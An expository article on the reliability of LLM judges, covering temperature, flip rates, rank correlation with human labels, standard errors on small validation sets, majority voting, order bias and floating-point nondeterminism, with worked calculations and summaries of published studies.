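# Reliability of LLM judges: temperature, rank correlation with human labels, and small validation sets

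## Background: judges, temperature, rank correlation and standard error

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare other models' outputs. Judges do work that people would otherwise do, such as grading essays or deciding which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They cost far less than human raters and work much faster, which makes them attractive for open-ended text with no answer key.

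A judge can be wrong, so researchers who rely on one usually give some reason to trust it. They often set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. They also often report a rank correlation between the judge's scores and the scores that people gave to a few hundred of the same outputs. Assessing how much either reason supports trusting the judge requires some basic probability and statistics.

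### Scoring and comparing

In pointwise judging, the model scores one response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. An item is the single response or pair to be judged, and a run is one pass of the judge over one or more items.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published prompts for both formats. Their pairwise prompt, shortened and reworded, amounts to this:

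> Act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers to the question below. Pick the answer that is more helpful, accurate and detailed. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Explain your choice briefly, then end with A, B, or C for a tie.

One of their test questions asks for the total price of five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose B. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 reached when given the question without the two answers.

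With six models and 80 questions, pointwise judging requires 480 scores, while comparing every pair of models requires 1,200 verdicts. The number of verdicts doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because many judges favor whichever answer comes first. Pointwise judging avoids this bias but can miss small differences between answers. The two formats can also disagree. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores into pairwise verdicts, these matched its direct pairwise verdicts on 70% of first-turn votes, and on 97% after they excluded ties and verdicts that changed with the order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between the two formats as a separate dimension of reliability.

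### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every candidate token it computes a raw number, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature, written T, enters just before that step. The software divides each logit z by T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a judge's verdict logits are 2.0 for "A" and 1.6 for "B", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature T = 1, the probability of A is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.6)), or about 60%. At T = 0.1, the logits become 20 and 16, and A rises to 98%. At T = 3, they become 0.67 and 0.53, and A falls to 53%.

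| T | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The last column is the probability that two independent runs give the same verdict. The column for B is also the expected flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. It drops from 40% at T = 1 to 2% at T = 0.1, even though the answers and the model's weak preference between them are unchanged, so a low temperature hides how close the call is. If people prefer B, lowering the temperature also raises the judge's error rate from 60% to 98%.

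In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) write the same formula directly for verdicts and point out that rescaling never changes their order. That holds for a judge that outputs only a verdict. If the judge writes an explanation first, the temperature applies at every token, and a different word early on can change the verdict's logits. If the most probable token had a 98% chance at each of 100 steps, only 13% of runs would choose it every time. Most of the other runs may well end in the same verdict, but the two-logit example can't show whether they do.

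T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which always picks the most probable next token. In principle the output is then fixed, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. This is because rounding in the underlying arithmetic can differ between runs, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

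A growing number of models no longer let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets any non-default temperature, and temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. The default is 1.0, according to Pozo Ramos's 2026 glossary entry *temperature*. OpenAI likewise rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to many companies' models. Researchers who use these models as judges can't set the temperature to zero, so they have to measure how much the verdicts vary.

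### Repeating, agreeing and generalizing

Calling a judge "reliable" can mean that it gives the same verdicts when rerun, that it agrees with people, or that the result would hold on other items. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Repeatability is how often the same judge gives the same verdict on the same item under the same settings. Measuring it takes repeated runs but no human labels, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score perfectly and still be useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found milder versions of this among 21 judges, all at temperature zero. They ran 16 of the judges three to five times per item, with caching off so that each run generated a fresh verdict. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. The researchers showed them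 each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position in about 69% of its verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in about 63%.

Measuring a judge's agreement with people requires human labels, and the items labelled by both humans and the judge form the validation set. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters. Weak agreement can also come from the human labels, since people disagree with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore first measures agreement among the humans. Nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain large disagreements with the judges.

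Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers count ties and correct for chance. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched human votes 66% of the time with ties included, against 33% for random guessing. Without ties, they matched 85% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Cohen's κ is a common correction for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance rate. With 80% agreement and a 50% chance rate, κ is 0.6. Norman and colleagues report that the judge with the highest κ on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human labels 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. A chance rate of 50% would give a κ of 0.70, so chance agreement on two-way choices can't explain the whole drop from 0.849 to 0.51. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the 84.9% excludes items that people called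 a tie.

A judge's rank and match rate can change with the items it judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. It ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness, and its match rate fell from 84% to 66%. Its MT-Bench results would therefore have been a poor guide to how well it checks mathematics.

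### Spearman's ρ

When the judge and humans both give scores, the usual summary of their agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces each set of scores with ranks and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks. The result ranges from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

Five responses might have human scores of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 and judge scores of 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The two human scores of 2 occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each gets the average rank of 2.5.

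| Response | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average rank is 3 in both columns. Subtracting it gives −2, −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 2 for the humans and −1, −2, 0, 1 and 2 for the judge. Multiply the two lists pairwise and add: 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8. The squares add up to 9.5 for the humans and 10 for the judge. So ρ = 8 / √(9.5 × 10) = 0.82. (The textbook shortcut based on squared rank differences gives 0.825 here. It is exact only without ties, and on a five-point scale with hundreds of responses nearly everything ties.)

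If we add 3 to every judge score, the ranks don't change and ρ is still 0.82, even though the judge now rates every response above the human score. A judge's constant tendency to score higher or lower than human raters is called its severity, and ρ doesn't measure it. Severity may not matter when ranking models, but it matters a great deal if the score decides who passes.

The choice of responses also affects ρ. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports a ρ of 0.81 between human ratings and those of its judge, GPT-5-mini, on 250 responses. The researchers drew 50 responses from each fifth of the score range. This tests the judge well across the whole scale, but if most scores bunch together, it usually gives a higher correlation than a random draw would, because clearly good and clearly bad responses are easy to rank. The four annotators also rated how appropriate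 the judge's judgments were, which suggests that they saw those judgments before giving their own scores. It would be a harder test if they had scored the responses without seeing the judge's scores.

### Standard error and the 95% interval

A validation set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value in the whole population. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p) / n).

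If a judge agrees with people on 80% of 300 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which here is from about 75% to 85%. If researchers drew many samples and built an interval this way from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. Correlations also have standard errors, but with a different formula.

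*AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, validates its judge on 300 items and reports 92.67% accuracy. The standard error is 1.5 points, which gives a reasonably precise 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 96%. But all the answers came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the interval applies only to similar answers from that model. The judge could be more or less accurate on a weaker model's answers, which matters because the benchmark is used to compare models. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the human labels.

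The same arithmetic applies to the best-known result in the field. On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 85% of 859 votes, and humans agreed with each other in 81% of 479. The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 2.2 points. The 4-point advantage therefore has an interval from roughly 0 to 8. Even this interval is too narrow, because the votes all concern the same 80 questions and so aren't independent. The data support the claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, but hardly support the claim that it agrees more often.

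### How the practice began

LLM judging in its present form dates from the spring of 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried it that March in a blog post introducing their chatbot Vicuna, while other groups worked on similar ideas. Their June paper named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it systematically. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues argued that models trained on human feedback already track human preferences fairly well and could stand in for slow, costly raters. On 22 June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put GPT-4's MT-Bench grades on a public leaderboard, next to ratings from 42,000 human votes. Papers in 2026 still cite the finding of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and humans in support of judges in general, though it concerns the GPT-4 of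 2023 and chatbots that are now obsolete. The 2023 paper was more careful than some of its successors. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped positions from 65% to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues left the examples out of their default prompt, partly because of the cost and because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

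## One comparison repeated fifty times

A direct way to measure a judge's repeatability is to give it the same comparison many times and count how often its verdict changes. An experiment published in 2026 did this with 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each question had two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from the stronger GPT-4o. The judges were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, each judge compared every pair of answers 50 times and also scored every answer 50 times on a 10-point scale. At temperature 0, each judge compared every pair 10 times.

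The pairwise prompt specified a single label (A, B or tie) with no explanation, so temperature acted almost directly on the verdict, as in the two-logit example.

### The flip rate

If a judge sees an item n times and gives its most common verdict m times, the item's flip rate is

f = 1 − m / n

On one mathematics item, GPT-4o-mini chose B in 27 of 50 trials, so its flip rate was f = 1 − 27/50 = 46%. With two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, the level expected from a coin toss. Allowing ties raises the maximum to 67%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning item, where it gave its most common verdict, a tie, in only 22 of 50 trials.

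| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, T = 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 95% interval for that mean | 7% to 19% | 8% to 20% |
| Median flip rate, T = 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Items with no flips in 50 trials | 11 of 29 | 14 of 29 |
| Items with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, T = 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The medians and intervals here come from the published flip rates of the individual items. The intervals are wide because 29 items is a small sample, and running each item more often would barely narrow them. The medians are far below the means because, for each judge, the eight items with flip rates above 20% account for more than three quarters of all flips.

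These are mostly different items for the two judges. Only two items appear in both groups of eight, about as many as chance would produce, and the correlation between the judges' flip rates is 0.11. For example, GPT-4o-mini never flipped on the two ethics items, while GPT-4.1-mini flipped on them 27% of the time. Items that are borderline for one judge may therefore not be borderline for another.

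Temperature zero helped both judges, but by different amounts. The mean flip rates there work out to 8 departures from the most common verdict in 290 trials for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for GPT-4.1-mini. All 23 came from seven items, so the gap between the judges depends on a few comparisons. Using 10 trials instead of 50 also makes temperature zero look slightly more consistent, because the most common verdict tends to take a larger share of a small sample by chance. An evenly split item would show an average flip rate of 38% in 10 trials and 44% in 50. That difference is far too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's drop from 13.3% to 2.8%.

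The pointwise scores were noisy too. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so 95% of single scores should fall within 1.2 points of the judge's average for that answer. If two answers score 8 and 9 in one run each, that is only weak evidence of which one the judge would usually rate higher. This noise made up 45% of the total variation in scores, though that share would probably have been lower if the answers had differed more in quality.

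The average gap between the two models' scores was only 0.19 to 0.36 points, and the experiment's author concluded that pairwise judging creates preferences that the scores don't support. The averages are weak evidence for this, because one model's answers could be clearly better on some questions and clearly worse on others, and the gaps would cancel. Fifty scores per answer are enough to estimate the gap on a single question to within about a quarter of a point, so the better test is whether judges still consistently pick the same winner on questions where that gap is near zero.

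### Majority voting

An obvious remedy for flips is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose that only two verdicts are possible, that the runs are independent and that an item has flip rate f. Three votes reproduce the judge's usual verdict if all three agree with it or exactly two do:

P₃ = (1 − f)³ + 3f(1 − f)²

In the experiment, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, so the flip rate was 13.4%. If every item flipped at that rate, a majority of three votes would match about 95% of the time (0.649 for all three matching plus 0.301 for exactly two). But when the author simulated voting by drawing from the recorded trials, three votes matched only about 90% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%.

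The discrepancy arises because the formula holds for each item separately and fails when applied to the average flip rate. For any odd number of votes k, the chance of a match is

Pₖ = Σ C(k, j) (1 − f)ʲ fᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. Extra votes help enormously on some items and hardly at all on others:

| Flip rate of the item | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes |
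|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 87% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 84% | 97% |
| 45% | 55% | 57% | 63% |

Applying the formula to each of GPT-4o-mini's 29 flip rates and averaging the results gives 90% for three votes and 94% for 11, close to the simulation. Four items with flip rates of 44% or 46% cause more than 80% of the mismatches that remain after 11 votes. The author classed 15 items as hard, each with a flip rate averaging at least 10% across the two judges. These items needed 15 votes to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

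On the closest items, the 50-trial reference verdict is unreliable. If GPT-4o-mini's true preference on the mathematics item is 54% to 46%, another 50 trials would give the other answer the majority about a quarter of the time. More votes would only establish the direction of a very slight preference, so recording the 54% or calling the item a tie is more informative. Averaging numerical scores similarly keeps information that a majority verdict discards.

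A majority vote also recovers only the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. Voting improved accuracy overall, with diminishing returns. But where a single verdict was right only 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of nine was right 0% of the time. The same binomial formula explains both results, since voting moves accuracy toward 100% when the judge is usually right and toward 0% when it is usually wrong.

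Voting can't remove the influence of the prompt either. The 2026 experiment tried a second prompt on ten items, with 20 trials per prompt for each judge. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and item. The author calls the two prompts equivalent in meaning, but the second also told the judge to think step by step, which may change how it reaches a verdict. Some of the five changes may have happened only because the items were close and a new set of trials came out differently.

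### From flips to rankings

The author estimates that if the judge evaluated each of 100 benchmark questions once, about 14 verdicts would differ from the judge's own majority verdict. The author calls these verdicts incorrect, but the experiment had no human labels, and some of them may be better than the majority verdict.

Flips also partly cancel out in a win count, since some favor one model and some the other. With GPT-4o-mini's flip rates, rerunning the judge on the same 100 items would give win rates with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate near 50% on 100 items is 5 points, which includes the noise from flips. A researcher who wants a more precise ranking will therefore often gain more from adding new questions than from repeating verdicts on the old ones.

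*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the effect on rankings. Four judges, all at temperature zero, compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed older model, ten times per item. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, although individual verdicts changed. With two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed between runs about half the time. Whether changed verdicts affect a ranking thus depends on the judge and on how close the models are.

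### Order effects and close pairs

In the fifty-trial experiment, the order of the two answers varied at random between trials. A flip could therefore come from random sampling or from a change in order, and setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling randomness. To interpret the flip rates, readers need to know whether "A" means the answer shown first or the answer from a particular model.

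The published verdicts suggest that "A" means a particular model's answer. If it meant the answer shown first, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would say A in about half the trials and B in the rest, for a flip rate near 50%. Yet both judges chose B in all 50 trials on the same reasoning item, which would mean that both picked the second answer every time. More likely, the author converted each verdict back to the answer it referred to.

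This undermines one of the experiment's main findings. The author reports that GPT-4o-mini favors the first position, because A won the majority on 21 of 29 items. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote answer A. If the labels follow the answers, the result shows a preference for that model's answers, and a preference for the first position would show up as flips. The author acknowledges that a judge's preference for its own writing may explain part of the result.

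Order may also explain many of the flips at temperature zero. If order alone decided the verdict on an item, its flip rate over ten randomly ordered trials would average 38%, close to the 33% average for GPT-4.1-mini's seven unstable items. The author attributes the remaining flips to small numerical variations in the provider's system. These do occur, but order effects fit the data at least as well. Separate flip rates for each order would help distinguish the two explanations.

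Norman and colleagues did measure them separately, and GPT-4o-mini was among their judges. At temperature zero on MT-Bench, its verdict differed from its majority verdict in 2.5% of runs, close to the 2.8% in the fifty-trial experiment. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of items. On the harder JudgeBench, the figures were 6.1% and 38.0%. For this judge, showing each pair in both orders would reveal far more instability than rerunning the pair in one order.

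Order can't explain all of the changes, because Ayyagari kept it fixed and verdicts still changed. Flip rates in that study ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above, since Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree. With two possible verdicts, that share is about 2f(1 − f), where f is the share of runs that give the less common verdict, so an item with f = 10% would score 18%. The disagreement was again concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that only about 12% of items produced all the disagreement.

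The choice of items probably matters as much as the choice of judge. In Ayyagari's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared answers from two Gemini models and had a flip rate of 2.9%, more than twenty times its rate in the main study. The main study compared ten models with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which probably made many comparisons easy, though the required output format also differed. The 29 pairs in the fifty-trial experiment were fairly difficult, since both answers were usually good. Their average flip rate of nearly 14% shows that verdicts on close comparisons can be unstable, but the rate would probably be lower on a benchmark where the better answer is often obvious.

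### Other judges and numerical scores

Both judges in the fifty-trial experiment came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't show whether temperature has the same effect on other companies' models. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions and answers from a company's internal chatbot. Each judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0.

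Lowering the temperature made the scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini clearly steadier and removed nearly all the variation in scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did little to steady the two Claude models' scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at temperature zero. Average scores barely changed for any judge, which suggests that temperature mainly affected the spread.

Scores for a few items can vary widely between runs even when the average spread is small. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but it scored a few of them 0 in some runs and 1 in others. A company that used these scores to decide which answers to send to customers would make some of those decisions at random.

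Some of the variation in Lau's results may have come from outside the judges' assessments. Judges sometimes broke the required output format, which caused the software that extracted the scores to produce wrong or invalid numbers. Unlike the judges in the label-only experiment, they also had to write their reasoning before each score. That could help explain why temperature zero reduced the variation so little for some models, although it doesn't explain why Gemini's scores became so steady.

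Lau had no human labels, but the prompt determined the correct score for some answers. It required judges to give zero to any answer that amounted to "I cannot answer this question". In one case, the chatbot replied that it couldn't provide a requested diagram. Gemini gave this reply full marks for completeness, on the grounds that it explained the limitation well, and GPT-4o gave it half marks. On a plain reading of the prompt, both should have given it zero.

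Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, extended repeated testing to three open-weight judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. They ran each judge three times at a temperature of 0.6 and measured its agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the judges decided whether news summaries were factually consistent with their sources, alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. On pairwise comparisons from MT-Bench, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on the summaries.

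Qwen, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of the MT-Bench items. The flip rates in the fifty-trial experiment suggest that each OpenAI judge would give three identical verdicts on about 73% of items at temperature 1. Substantial flipping therefore isn't confined to one provider, but the comparison doesn't show that the OpenAI models are steadier judges, because the items differ.

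Because the summaries had human labels, Haldar and Hockenmaier could also check whether voting made the judges more accurate. They used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that both kinds count equally.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
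| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting gained 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times the compute. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling, which amounts to temperature zero, hurts accuracy. Their evidence for this is weak, because the losses against an average single run were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, while the standard deviations between ordinary runs were 2.1, 0.5 and 0.3.

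## A safety-test grader that changed its verdict at temperature zero

A judge's verdicts can still vary with the temperature set to zero, either because the evaluation software never sends the setting to the model or because the model's output varies anyway. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found both problems in aisev, an open-source tool for testing the safety of AI systems.

Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev (AI Safety Evaluation Environment) in September 2025. According to Japan AISI (2026), the tool puts into practice the institute's guides on safety evaluation and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It uses a language model as a judge, which Tamba calls the grader, to decide whether a response passes or fails. A company could use these verdicts to decide whether to deploy a system.

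### An unset temperature

The aisev code called the grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0 without warning. When Tamba repeated the grading 20 times, the verdicts on some items disagreed in up to about half of the runs.

For a pass/fail verdict, that is close to the worst possible result. If the figure counts departures from the more common verdict, the item passed about 10 times and failed about 10 times. If it counts pairs of runs that disagree, the split was about 12 to 8. Either way, a single run would have shown very little about how the grader usually judged that item.

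How much this matters depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. Suppose a system always passes 95 items on a 100-item test, and the grader's verdict on each of the other five is a coin toss. The total score would have a standard deviation of only 1.1 items between runs. But if the system had to pass every item, it would pass the test in one run out of 32. A developer who ran the test 32 times would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

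*The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, also left its judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the default temperature. The study includes a check on the judge's consistency. The researchers ran each tested model five times per prompt with greedy decoding, and on some prompts all five responses were identical, character for character. Any disagreement among the labels for those responses had to come from the judge.

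Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for a Llama model and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Those nine were among the 81 prompts on which Qwen's behavior had appeared to change, and the judge may have caused some of the other 72 apparent changes as well. The judge was much less consistent on Qwen's responses than on Llama's, even at the same settings, so a study comparing how consistent two models are could mistake the judge's noise for a difference between the models.

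### What seven borderline items can show

Setting aisev's grader to temperature zero reduced the verdict flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. The strictest configuration set top_k to 1, which forces greedy decoding at any temperature by letting the software choose only the most probable token. The verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still varied under that setting.

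A single changed verdict shows that temperature zero doesn't make grading deterministic, but seven items are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. The usual standard error formula is unreliable for such a small sample, so we can use an exact binomial calculation instead, which gives a 95% interval of 4% to 71% for 2 items out of 7. This interval applies only to borderline items, and only if the seven were a random sample of them.

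To estimate the effect on a whole test, an evaluator would also need to know how many of its items are borderline. If two sevenths of the borderline items vary, then about 0.6% of all items have unstable verdicts when 2% of the test is borderline, and about 9% do when 30% is borderline. Studies that rerun whole benchmarks are a better guide to typical rates. Ayyagari found average flip rates of about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero on two large benchmarks.

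The remaining five or six items may not be fully stable either. If the grader departs from its usual verdict on an item 3% of the time, 20 runs still have a 54% chance of all agreeing. After 20 identical verdicts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the item's flip rate is 14%.

Choosing borderline items makes sense for Tamba's purpose, because a random sample of 7 might have contained none that flipped. But it makes before-and-after comparisons harder. If a researcher selects items because they flipped in one set of runs, the flip rate in those runs will be too high, and part of any later improvement will only reflect how the items were chosen. A fair comparison needs fresh runs at both settings.

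### From a rounding error to a changed verdict

Greedy decoding involves no random draws. If the verdict changes when the text and the model are the same, the logits have probably changed, most likely because of rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a standard example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer doesn't keep enough digits to store 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly and rounds it to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

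Adding small numbers can cause the same problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the grader's logit for "fail" is 2.01. Its logit for "pass" is the sum of 2.00 and six copies of 0.004. If the computer adds the small numbers to 2.00 one at a time, every total rounds back to 2.00, and the grader chooses "fail". If it adds the six small numbers together first, it gets 0.024. Adding 2.00 then gives 2.024, which rounds to 2.02, and the grader chooses "pass".

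Three digits is fairly realistic. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores between two and three significant decimal digits, although the hardware usually keeps more while adding. Each logit also depends on a very large number of such sums, computed layer after layer.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum into parts, work on them in parallel and combine the results. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, point out that running a language model normally involves almost no operations whose result depends on which part finishes first. If the server processes exactly the same batch of requests twice, it gets exactly the same numbers. They therefore reject the popular explanation that the order of addition changes from run to run mainly because the parts finish at unpredictable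 times.

Servers process requests from many users in batches because this uses the hardware more efficiently. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. Users can't see or control the other requests in their batch, so the variation looks random to them.

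Most of these differences have no effect on the output, because the most probable token is usually well ahead. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the logit for "pass" is 0.01 higher than the logit for "fail". At T = 1, "pass" has a probability of 50.25%, and a shift of 0.02 toward "fail" lowers it to 49.75%. At temperature zero, the same shift changes the verdict every time. It would not change the verdict if the lead were 0.4, as in the earlier two-logit example. Temperature zero can therefore remove most flips from a judge that outputs only a verdict and still leave a few.

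In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) saw verdicts change when they reran, at temperature zero, judges that compared the safety of two answers. They suggest that a changed verdict may not be a problem, since the judge may rate the two answers about equally safe. They recommend averaging repeated runs, which would record such a tie as a preference near 50%.

This reassuring explanation applies less well to judges that reason before giving a verdict, because the near-tie may be between two ordinary words early in the reasoning. Changing one of those words can lead the judge to consider different points and reach a different verdict, even a highly confident one. Longer reasoning also creates more opportunities for a flip. If one token in 10,000 flips, a one-token verdict will almost never change, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning have a 39% chance of containing at least one flip,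 though many such flips won't affect the verdict.

Neither Tamba nor Ayyagari could observe the servers behind the models they tested. Ayyagari treats rounding, batching and hardware changes as hypotheses. Some large models also send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network, and other requests in the batch may affect which parts process it. Rerunning a hosted judge can show how much its verdicts vary, but finding the cause requires control of the server.

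### Eighty texts from one prompt

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines had that control. They asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The other differences came later. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so the experiment shows how easily wording can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often a judge's verdict would change.

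Atil and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how often all runs produced the same text and how often they produced the same final answer. The final answer matters most for a judge, and it can vary too. Across ten runs of five hosted models on eight tasks, they found differences in accuracy of up to 15%, although they had configured the models to be deterministic.

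Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, for three operations so that the additions for each request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The fix slows the model down because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split up each batch. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a later overview by the software company Morph, puts the overhead at about 34%. Either slowdown would be reasonable for a validation set of a few hundred items, but a company serving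 millions of users has a strong reason to avoid it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li et al., NeurIPS 2025) measured the effect of rounding errors by varying the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU under greedy decoding. With bfloat16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. To reduce this variation, the paper proposes storing the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing the calculations in 32 bits.

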